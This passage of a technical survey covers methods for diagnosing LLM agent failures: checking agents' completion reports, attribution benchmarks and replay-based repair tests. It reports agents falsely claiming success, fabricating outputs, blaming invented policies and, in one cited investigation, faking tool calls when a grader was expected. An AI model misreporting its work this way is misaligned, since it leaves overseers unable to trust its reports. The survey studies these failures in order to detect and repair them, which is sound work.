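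Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in *AgentSWE*, where they asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. In nine of 61 final reports, the agents claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. All nine reports claimed success, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. An engineer with little time could therefore check the reports that claim full success first.

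### How accurately software can check reports

FaithDetector, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into claims and compares each with the earlier trace, using the categories Yang and colleagues defined. On 2,356 claims, their detector found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its F1, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.1%. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model had an F1 of 80.4% and found 59.7% of them. The test excluded claims that the annotators couldn't settle, so these figures apply only where the records were good enough to judge a claim.

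Judging a whole run at once seems to work much less well. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in simulated customer-service tasks, then asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed its task. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (chance is 0.5) under any of five ways of asking, partly because the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. These judges were older than GPT-6 Astra, which may account for some of the difference.

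Advani classed 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks as false successes. The figure was only 3% for failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. But the classification relied on the wording of the closing message and the failure of the whole task, so an agent that truthfully reported one completed refund and overlooked another could also count as a false success. Checking each claim would avoid this mistake.

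### Overclaim or fair inference

Whether a false report is a fabrication depends on what was in the agent's input when it wrote the report, so the same false statement can be invented in one run and reasonable in another.

| What the agent received | What it reported | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled text in place of a balance | A specific balance | Fabrication |
| An error from the email tool | That it had sent the email | Overclaim |
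| A plausible count from a search that ignored a filter | That count | Fair inference from a faulty tool |
| The same count, with a warning that it failed a check | That count, with no caveat | Overclaim |
| A successful status and an empty list | That no records exist | Usually a fair inference |

Counting an agent's report as fabrication when its tool returned an empty list is contentious. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four models tools that failed silently and classed 56.6% of 396 responses as fabrication. That figure includes agents that received an empty list and reported that there were no transactions. A working tool would normally return an empty list when there are no transactions, so it seems wrong to blame the model unless something else in its input suggested a fault.

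Incomplete data is harder to classify. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent had correctly summed the rows it received. But the fabrication rate for partial data rose from 38% to 52% when the agents could not reason in writing before acting, so some agents must have been able to notice that data was missing.

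An agent can also infer a result from what a command normally does. FaithDetector flagged a claim that installing software packages had generated a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded, and the command normally creates it.

When a main agent delegates work to subagents, it may repeat a false report from one of them. Smyth and colleagues combine the files that all the agents read, so their measure shows that the final report was false but not which agent first made the claim. The engineer would have to read the subagent's log and decide whether the main agent should have checked the report.

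A false reason for a failure can also mislead the engineer. When Singh added wording about privacy and confidential information to the prompt, the share of responses that blamed a nonexistent policy for a broken tool rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. An engineer might then inspect permissions when the tool needs fixing. In some of these responses, the models may have misread the prompt rather than invented a policy, because the added wording prohibited sharing restricted information but didn't define what counted as restricted.

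### What the log cannot settle

A log may show that the shop's email service accepted a message, but not that the message reached the customer. Even records of work on a computer can be inadequate. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 claims they collected because the records didn't show what state the work was in, although the agent had admitted a problem in every case.

An agent's own commands can also remove the evidence needed to check its report. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the summary lines of its output, then reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary can appear alongside warnings. The engineer would need the checker's full output to see whether there were any.

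A log also doesn't establish that the model used what it received. In Smyth and colleagues' study, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in their input. In the remaining cases, the log would show that the agent had read the evidence, but not why it failed to report the defect.

The log itself may be false. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, from agents that expected a grader to inspect their work. The harness should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't alter it.

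Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show that a missing step caused the wrong answer. If the shop's assistant skipped the order lookup but also retrieved last year's sale page, the lookup might not have prevented the error. The assistant could have learned that the jacket came from the sale, relied on that page, and still told the customer 30 days.

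## Finding the decisive error in an agent's trace

The shop's run is short enough for an engineer to read the whole trace. Runs with several agents can last more than 100 steps, and a mistake near the start may spoil everything after it. To save engineers from reading all of that, researchers have tried giving the trace of a failed run to a language model and asking it to name the agent or component responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is usually the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

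### Three ways to show a model the log

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Who&When, their set of 184 failed runs. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, which are 5 to 10 steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system that includes a web-browsing agent, and are 5 to 130 steps long. Labelling all 184 runs took three experts about 84 hours.

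They compared three ways of prompting a model:

- **All at once.** The model receives the task and the whole log, and names the agent, the step and the reason.
- **Step by step.** The model receives the log up to the first step, then up to the second, and so on. Each time, it answers whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the work. The search stops at the first "yes".
- **Binary search.** The model chooses the half of the log that is more likely to contain the critical mistake, then the half of that half, until one step remains. A log of 100 steps takes seven questions.

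The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two groups of runs and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent, but it named the wrong step more often than random guessing would. Going step by step made the model worse at identifying the agent, because it commits to the first error it suspects before it can see whether another agent corrected it.

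Zhang and colleagues also combined the all-at-once and step-by-step methods, using the whole log to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One runs, this raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% with the step-by-step method alone, but used nearly nine times as much text as the all-at-once method.

Accuracy fell as runs got longer, and was close to zero for all three methods on runs of more than about 90 steps. Near misses were more common, and on the Magentic-One runs the all-at-once method came within five steps of the expert label 43.1% of the time. Reading 11 steps instead of 130 still saves an engineer some work, provided they can tell when the error is outside those 11 steps.

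### What the agent had in front of it

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it was responding to. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to include those inputs. They ran CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. The benchmark consists of the 220 runs that failed, out of 380.

Software placed between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply, so an engineer can open any step and read the input, the output and any tool results. The record also includes metadata such as the agents' standing prompts, their tools and the system's code. Given the annotator agreement described earlier (0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step), the labels are reasonably consistent but far from certain.

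The best method that only read the records was itself an agent. It could list all the outputs and then open the steps it wanted to examine. Using GPT-4o and the correct answer to the task, it named the right component in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%. (Letting it rerun a few steps raised step accuracy slightly, to 33.3%.)

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record.

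| What the method could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The reported 76% improvement in step accuracy from full records is a relative gain, equal to about 13 percentage points. Removing only the inputs from the records loses 11 of those points.

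Chen and colleagues also reviewed Who&When and judged that in at least 21% of its cases, or about 39 runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. Zhang and colleagues' experts still agreed on a label for every run. If Chen and colleagues are right, some of those labels are partly guesswork, and a method may lose marks for a diagnosis as reasonable as the experts'. Who&When includes the standing prompts for the teams that CaptainAgent assembled, but these don't show what an agent had received by a given step.

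Diagnosis would be almost impossible for the shop without the assistant's inputs, because that is where the histories differ. If the shop's log kept only the assistant's replies, "you have 30 days" would look the same in histories (a) to (d), and (e) would add only a claim to have checked the order.

| Cause | What the assistant's input contained |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | No returns policy |
| Retrieval failure | The page on full-price goods |
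| Staleness | Last year's sale page |
| Specification failure | This year's sale page, and an instruction to give the standard window |
| Missing execution step | The returns policy, but no record of the order |

You can't tell from such a log whether a figure came from an outdated document or the model invented it. Adding the retriever's results would help but might not be enough, because the harness can shorten or drop a page before the model receives it. The shop has to record the input as the model received it.

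Even with full records, early mistakes are hard to find. When the decisive step fell in the first third of a Magentic-One run, the method found it 8% of the time, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Late failures often leave an obvious sign, such as a crash or conflicting evidence. An outdated page usually enters the run near the start and causes no error message. Most decisive steps in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent were also early, so the method did worst on the most common cases.

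### Tracing how an error spreads

Later methods give the model more help than a log and a question. Liao and colleagues start from the step where the failure becomes visible and work backwards. In the shop's run with a checking agent, the steps would be as follows:

1. Find where the wrong answer appears, which is the reply giving 30 days.
2. Follow the information back to its source. The reply repeats the approved draft, and the draft took its figure from the retrieved page.
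3. Read forwards along that path, marking where an error enters, where an agent passes it on, and where an agent changes or corrects it.
4. Look separately for loops, in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress.
5. Choose up to four candidate steps and ask the model which repair would have rescued the run.

Using GPT-4o without access to the correct answer, this method found the decisive step in 50.0% of the short Who&When runs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs. The search for loops mattered most in the short runs, where accuracy fell to 33.3% without it.

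The last stage involves no reruns, so the method still depends on a model's judgment of what a repair would have done. The method may also be fitted to one model, since three newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached only about 40% on the short runs.

### Learning from runs that succeeded

Labelled failures are expensive, but most working systems produce plenty of successful runs. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small network on about 100 of these. An open language model first turns each step into a list of numbers, $h_t$. The network learns how those numbers normally change over a successful run, and produces its own version, $\hat h_t$. In a failed run, each step gets an anomaly score,

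$$e_t=\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert^2,$$

which is large when the step departs from the learned pattern. The method flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold. They set the threshold so that about one step in five from a successful run would exceed it, which means a good many false alarms by design.

On failures from the same kind of task as the training runs, the version with a threshold had an F1 of 0.44, against 0.18 for GPT-5. The gap is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 did worse than choosing one step at random, which scored 0.26, and a standard anomaly detector that scored each step separately reached 0.41.

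On Who&When, the three steps the method flagged included the decisive one in 45.1% of runs. This figure isn't comparable with the accuracies above, because the method had three guesses. Yeh and colleagues report that one random guess was right 13.7% of the time, so three different random guesses would succeed in roughly 41% of runs. The scores rank steps better than that comparison implies (AUROC of 0.76), and computing them takes milliseconds once the lists of numbers are available, so an engineer could use them to decide where to start reading.

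*AgentSoV* (2026) criticises anomaly scoring because it gives no explicit account of where and how the abnormal behaviour entered. The method would probably also miss the error with last year's sale page, because a run that fetches the page, reads it and answers from it looks just like the successful runs from before the policy changed.

### Linking agents and steps

Whether a step is a mistake often depends on which agent took it. Skipping a check is serious for an agent whose job is checking but harmless for one that formats replies. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a small network that combines each step with the steps before and after it. The network treats the two directions separately because earlier steps help to show whether an action was wrong, while later ones show its effects. It then summarises each agent from that agent's own steps and uses the summary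 to help assess each of them.

After training on 3,208 labelled runs from a dataset called TracerTraj, the network named the right agent in 81.0% of 790 other runs from that dataset and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, the figures were 45.7% and 20.1%. Random guessing would find about 14% of the steps there, so little of what the network had learned carried over.

The network was more useful when its scores were added to a language model's prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3% of Who&When runs on its own and in 43.5% with the scores. The network alone also did much worse than the combination, so the two probably make different mistakes.

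### The best current scores

Newer models do much better, even with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o's best results with any of the three original methods were 25.5% and 8.8%. The new percentages are consistent with only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so each long run is worth 3.6 points and the order of the leading models means little.

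All five commercial models beat all seven small open ones (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) at finding the step with the decisive error, in both groups of runs. These results suggest that larger models are reliably better at this, although Zheng and colleagues, who reported them, conclude otherwise.

They also trained probes on the small models' hidden states. On the short runs, these probes found the decisive step 37% to 48% of the time, while no prompt got a small model above 24%. The researchers take this to mean that the hidden states contain more information about the error than the models' answers show. That may be true, but only the probes learned from labelled runs. Because the short runs have at most ten steps, a probe could gain a lot just by learning where mistakes tend to occur.

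*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) appears to have the best result on all 184 runs. Its method identifies the earlier steps that each step relied on, then checks whether the agent misread a correct source, accepted a claim without verifying it, used information that did not apply, or passed on an earlier error. A model then rereads the whole log with these findings attached and chooses one step as the decisive error.

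The method was right on 54.0% of the short runs and 31.0% of the Magentic-One runs, or 86 of 184 (47%) overall. The same model without the findings was right on 77, so the extra checking added a net nine correct diagnoses but still left more than half of the answers wrong.

### Why scores from different datasets don't compare

The same method can look excellent or poor depending on the dataset.

| Method | Failed runs | Right step |
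|---|---|---|
| BLADE | Magentic-One runs in Who&When | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro | 80.9% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 63.3% |
| ASCon | Who&When | 20.1% |

The first two rows involve the same agent system, but the failures in Who&When happened naturally, while researchers inserted those in Who&When Pro. An inserted fault is probably easier to spot because it interrupts a run that was otherwise going well. A model that was simply shown the whole log found 78.7% of the inserted faults. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because methods already identify nearly all of their faults.

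Inserted faults can also leave clues that identify the faulty step without any diagnosis. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro, the faulty step was the only one whose text differed from the system's own progress record. A program that only compared the two could have scored 78% on these runs. They removed these records before testing. A score obtained with the records left in would not show that a model can diagnose errors.

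Benchmarks also differ in whether they label the decisive error, every error, or the mistake that sets off a chain of others (*DCFA*, 2026). They differ too in what a method can observe and in how researchers score it (*RecordRoute*, 2026). Who&When and TraceElephant define the decisive step slightly differently. In their written guidelines, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, which isn't always the one that made the earliest decisive error.

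Advice about which method to use may not carry over to new traces any better than scores do. On Who&When, GPT-4o found more of the decisive steps when it went through the log step by step than when it read the whole log at once. On TraceElephant, reading the whole log worked better, finding 28.1% of the decisive steps compared with 16.7% for going step by step. A team choosing a method for its own system would learn more from labelling 50 of its own failures than from a published ranking.

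### When the right step still leaves the cause open

Even when one of these methods correctly locates an error, the engineer still has to find out what went wrong there before repairing it. If the error is in the retrieval at step 1 of the shop's run, the retriever may have missed the sale page or fetched last year's version. If the error is in the assistant's answer, the assistant may have invented the figure or skipped the order lookup.

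A specification failure fits even less well. In history (d), the shop wrote the bad instruction before the run began, so no step in the log is wrong. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and their all-at-once prompt tells the model to do the same. Under those rules, the shop's bad instruction would be recorded as the assistant's error.

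The labels can also omit fabrication. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a fact and a second agent that should have caught it, and they assign the failure to the second agent. Fixing the second agent may well be more useful, but anyone counting fabrications from these labels would miss this one. Yeh and colleagues' definition of an error covers hallucinations, wrong tool calls and unhandled tool errors, but not staleness, such as an accurate quotation from an outdated page.

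A few projects try to name the kind of failure. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of their network to choose among 14 failure modes. On the dataset it was trained for, its F1 was 86.5% for identifying the faulty agents but only 38.3% for the failure modes. On Who&When, its F1 for the failure modes fell to 7.4%.

The findings in *BLADE* are closer to causes because they separate misreading a correct page from passing on a bad one, and those errors need different repairs. But Guo and colleagues scored only whether the method identified the right agent and step, not whether each finding was right. On Who&When, decisions the method flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step only 11.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for unflagged decisions.

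*LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer geographic questions about a changing world, uses a model to propose causes for each failure from 12 categories. The model cites evidence from the run and separates what the agent observed from other information. If the evidence is too thin, the cause stays on record as an uncertain hypothesis, with a note of what is missing. The shop could use the same procedure with its own five causes.

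Researchers could test the general methods this way too. Who&When already includes a written reason for every failure, and researchers could sort these reasons into the five causes. However, at least a fifth of the runs would lack the evidence to check the classification. TraceElephant would be a better place to start because its records include the inputs.

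## Replaying failed runs to test a diagnosis

A diagnosis made by reading a trace is a hypothesis. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that reading a finished run can't show whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. When a trace contains two faults, such as a skipped lookup and an outdated page, an engineer can test which one mattered by correcting one of them, rerunning the system and checking whether the answer changes.

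### Why one successful rerun proves little

A rerun can succeed without any repair, because a model's output varies. Engineers can limit this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. But *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models still vary at that setting, because the provider processes requests in batches and rounding errors depend on batch size. One different word early in a run can send an agent to a different web page.

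*Repair or Resample?* repeated 54 successful agent runs three times each at temperature zero, with nothing changed. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. Some failed runs will likewise succeed by chance when replayed.

A rerun can also produce the right answer while the original fault remains. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. Neither the failed run nor a plain rerun obtained the weather records, but the rerun produced the accepted answer of 30%, with an acknowledgment that it was based on general historical patterns.

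Rerunning from an early step can make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. Suppose the assistant greets the customer at step 1 and misreads the returns page at step 5. A rerun from step 1 gives the model another chance at step 5, so the greeting may appear to have caused the error. Shah proposes rerunning many times from each step and attributing the failure to the latest step from which a rerun can still change the outcome. Shah tested this only on small artificial models with known causes. The method would also miss any fault that recurs on every rerun. If the shop's retriever always fetches last year's page, rerunning that step changes nothing, and the engineer has to replace the page.

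### DoVer: correct a step, then rerun

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, built an automated version of this test after reviewing 29 of the failures in Who&When. They judged the experts' label uncertain in 14 of them, often because the agents had made several attempts at the task and each attempt contained its own mistake. DoVer therefore tests each attempt separately:

1. A model splits the log into attempts, cutting it wherever the agents made a new plan.
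2. For each attempt, a model proposes a faulty step, the agent responsible and a reason.
3. A model writes a correction, which changes either the plan or an instruction to one of the agents.
4. The software restores the system to its state just before that step, applies the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.
5. A model compares the new runs with the old one, checking whether the agents carried out the correction and how many milestones of a human solution they reached.

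A hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It is partly confirmed if fewer succeed but, in at least two reruns, the agents carried out the correction and got at least 20% further through the milestones. It is refuted if the agents carried out the correction but didn't get that much further. In all other cases, it stays open.

Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on two systems. Magentic-One worked on questions from two benchmarks for general assistants, and a team of agents built with the AG2 framework worked on maths problems. The agents used GPT-4o, which also wrote the corrections.

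| Tasks | Corrections tested | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (Magentic-One) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty (Magentic-One) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level (Magentic-One) | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus maths (AG2) | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

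The success rates count reruns, not failed tasks. Most failed tasks on Magentic-One contained several attempts, and each got its own correction.

In one refuted case, the proposed cause was that the browsing agent could not find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and the run still failed after it followed a correction to open it again. A case can also be left open because the agent lacks a capability that the correction requires. In one such case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and fixed the agent's handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three cases it had left open.

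The DoVer paper compares DoVer with two methods that ask the system to criticise its own final answer. Neither method fixed any of the 26 failed tasks in the mixed GAIA set. But the paper reports no comparison with rerunning the same steps uncorrected, so some of DoVer's successes and confirmed hypotheses may be luck.

### Feeding the recorded run back to the system

*Repair or Resample?* includes that comparison, on a different set of failures. Its researchers gave 200 web tasks to systems built with AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and kept the 536 runs that failed as a dataset called SymFail. Their software, SymTrace, had recorded every request to a model or tool and every reply. To replay a run, SymTrace does the following:

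1. It restarts the system with the same task and settings.
2. It intercepts each request and checks its position and content against the record.
3. If the request matches, it returns the recorded reply without contacting the model or tool. If not, it stops.
4. At the chosen step, it adds any correction to the request, then lets the models and tools respond live.

In a replay, the system receives the same replies as in the failed run up to the chosen step, so any difference in the outcome comes from the correction or from variation after that step.

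Three annotators independently marked the earliest step where an error was correctable and connected to the failure. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs. Agreement (kappa) was 0.81 on the type of step, such as a tool call or a final answer, and 0.62 on the main category of failure. A fourth annotator then decided the final labels. The final set of categories differed from the first three annotators' combined labels in 21.1% of runs, and in 18.7% the complete final annotation matched none of theirs. The labels for the step are probably more reliable than the labels for the category.

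The researchers first checked how often a failed run would fail the same way again at temperature zero with no correction. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the failure 68.0% of the time, and replaying the run up to the marked step did so 80.8% of the time. Replay's advantage was modest partly because the marked errors tended to come early. In 71% of runs, SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded events. When it could reuse nine or more, replay's reproduction rate was 25.7 percentage points higher than the rerun's.

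They then compared ways of repairing the failures.

| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction to recheck, at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| The same instruction, at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Whole-task rerun with general criticism of the old answer | 3 | 3.73% |
| Whole-task rerun with a request to reflect on the old answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain whole-task rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
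| Specific instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

SymTrace uses fixed rules to flag symptoms such as a repeated action or an ignored error, and a judge model confirms or rejects them. It then replays the run to the first step with strong enough evidence and adds an instruction listing the symptoms and their evidence.

Replaying from the suspicious step with a targeted hint repaired 108 failures, compared with 20 for replaying from a random step with a general instruction, so replay alone doesn't explain the method's success. The researchers didn't try the general instruction at the suspicious step, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of a more specific hint. Each failure also got only one targeted replay, so we can't tell which of the 108 would have recovered anyway.

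### How many successes a repair needs

To credit a repair in a single case, the engineer needs repeated replays and a baseline. Suppose the shop knows that 7% of replays from a certain step succeed with no repair. It makes a correction there and replays the run 20 times. If the correction does nothing, the chance of at least $k$ successes is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.07^{i}\,0.93^{\,20-i}.$$

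| Successes in 20 replays | Chance of at least that many with a useless repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.2% |

By the usual 5% significance standard, the repair must succeed four times before we can credit it with any effect. Even then, it would work only about one time in five, which is evidence that the step matters but not a reason for the shop to release the repair.

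The threshold rises if the shop tries several repairs. With five useless repairs, the chance that at least one reaches four successes is 21%. Requiring six successes lowers that chance to about 1%. The threshold also rises if the baseline is a rough estimate. If the shop made only 20 uncorrected replays and one succeeded, the correction would need six successes to pass the same 5% standard on Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both sets of replays.

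Twenty replays can also miss a real but weak improvement. A repair that raises the success rate from 7% to 20% would produce four or more successes only 59% of the time.

The shop should measure its own baseline rather than use a published average. The 6.90% for plain reruns allows three attempts, or about 2.4% per attempt if every failure had the same chance of recovering. The baseline also depends heavily on where the replay starts. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this baseline for 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online retailer, selected because they rarely recovered when restarted just before the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund. But when they restarted the runs from random steps and repeated the agent's own action there, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

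At a baseline of 27.7%, a repair would need ten successes in 20 replays rather than four. DoVer's rule of two successes in three is just as sensitive to the baseline. A useless correction would pass 1.4% of the time at a baseline of 7% and 19% of the time at 27.7%.

Canale and Soulis therefore give each correction its own baseline. A model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points. Runs with its corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time, so runs that repeated the original actions at the same steps succeeded about 4.5% of the time.

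### What a successful repair leaves open

A correction, like a rewritten instruction, can work just by giving the agent the answer. The model that writes DoVer's corrections sees the true answer but is told not to reveal it. Canale and Soulis go further and remove or shorten free text in the replacement action so that it can't carry a message to the agent. But the action can still do the agent's work, for example by issuing the correct refund.

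Different repairs may fix the same failed run. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email, but the email was missing or incomplete.

| Replacement action | Models that proposed it | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email (step 43) | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a certain order (step 34) | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
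| Look up another order (step 34) | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund (step 42) | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Correcting the email and looking up the right order both appear to help, although five runs are too few to be sure about the lookup. Canale and Soulis count either as a valid repair and say their score does not identify the root cause.

Trying many corrections also makes it easier to blame a step that didn't cause the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to a step if any one of three replacements turns it into a success, and doesn't replay the original step for comparison. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). But on three of its four benchmarks, which account for 354 of those repairs, a model predicted how the rerun would end and nobody executed it.

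A failed repair doesn't rule out the suspected fault either. The correction may be badly worded, or a second fault may be enough to make the answer wrong, as in the earlier case where the shop had to repair two defects together. DoVer would probably label the hypothesis refuted, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one unsuccessful correction. The engineer should correct both faults and then reintroduce each in turn.

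Replay can separate causes better when the engineer changes only what the model received. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) replays a run from a fixed decision point with edited input to test whether information was missing, degraded, buried among other text or polluted by it. This is the earlier test of swapping the retrieved text, applied at a single point in a long run.

### When the replay is not the same run

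Systems outside the recording can change between runs. In one SymFail case, Wikipedia's server answered normally in the original run but returned an error for too many requests during the replay. Returning a recorded reply also doesn't repeat the original action's effects. If the shop's assistant created a returns label before the chosen step, SymTrace would supply the old "success" message without creating a new label, and a later step might not find one. Conversely, if an engineer corrects the conversation but leaves the database alone, a wrong refund that the assistant has already issued remains in place.

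Some differences between a replay and the original run are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated agent environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, runs restored from 9 of the 24 states differed from the original. When tools failed 20% of the time, runs restored from 20 states did. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final grades never changed, and the test involved no model, so the effect on a real diagnosis is unknown.

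In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Only 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised that to 68. Most mismatches were harmless differences in text, and the counts with and without resetting differed by only four runs when printed output was ignored. However, in one pair that had passed every check, both replays gave the same response to the same further request but wrote different data to the database.

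Before testing a correction, the engineer should replay the run unchanged and compare the output and stored data with those of the original. These replays also provide the baseline for judging the correction.

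## Failures studied in deployed systems

Replays and controlled tests begin with a wrong answer that somebody has already noticed, but in a deployed system a wrong answer can go unnoticed for weeks. Once it is found, the operator, a user, the vendor or an outside auditor may name the cause. They see different evidence, and some of them have a stake in which cause is named.

### One assistant and 22 silent failures

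*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs on a single computer. It exchanges messages with its user on WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs collect and summarise notes and send out the results. Wu wrote full accounts of 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system failed even though every automatic check passed.

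| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A monitoring script's own alarm never went off |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hid an error or removed its cause | 5 | An alert said only "502: Bad Gateway" when a model provider's free quota had run out |
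| A plausible false output took the place of an error | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that never happened |
| Somebody missed a setup step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

Wu reports that the failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a note saying "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The software treated any text in that file as a signal to reply with a fixed code word when nothing needed attention. It also deleted that code word from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies.

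The 60-day case was harder to diagnose because the operating system was denying both the scheduled programs and the diagnostic tools access to the drive. The tools therefore returned nothing, which the diagnostic procedure recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

A person reading the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, but that is partly because Wu chose only silent failures, and an error that a test caught would never have become one. Wu also sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, so a less attentive operator might notice fewer failures, or notice them later.

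### From a malformed character to an invented crisis

The invented crisis began with a fault that had nothing to do with language models.

1. A nightly job used a model to extract themes from about 290 notes. Some text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character crashed the code that was writing a request to the model, so the system sent only part of the request.
3. The software that passes requests to the model rejected this one with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
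4. The job's logging function printed its messages to the output channel that another script was reading as data. The script stored the error messages as if they were themes from the notes.
5. A second request asked a model to find connections between the stored themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

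Under the rule of blaming the earliest faulty stage, the malformed character would be the cause. Wu calls the character only the trigger, because the web will always contain others, and gives more weight to the logging function that turned an error into data. The most important of Wu's several repairs was a single redirection that sent diagnostic messages to the error channel.

### Should the model have noticed?

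Wu argues that in all four fabrication incidents the model behaved exactly as it was trained to, and that the fault lay in what the system supplied. Some of the incidents support this better than others.

| What reached the model | What the user received | What produced the false content |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages stored as themes | An analysis of a platform crisis | The model |
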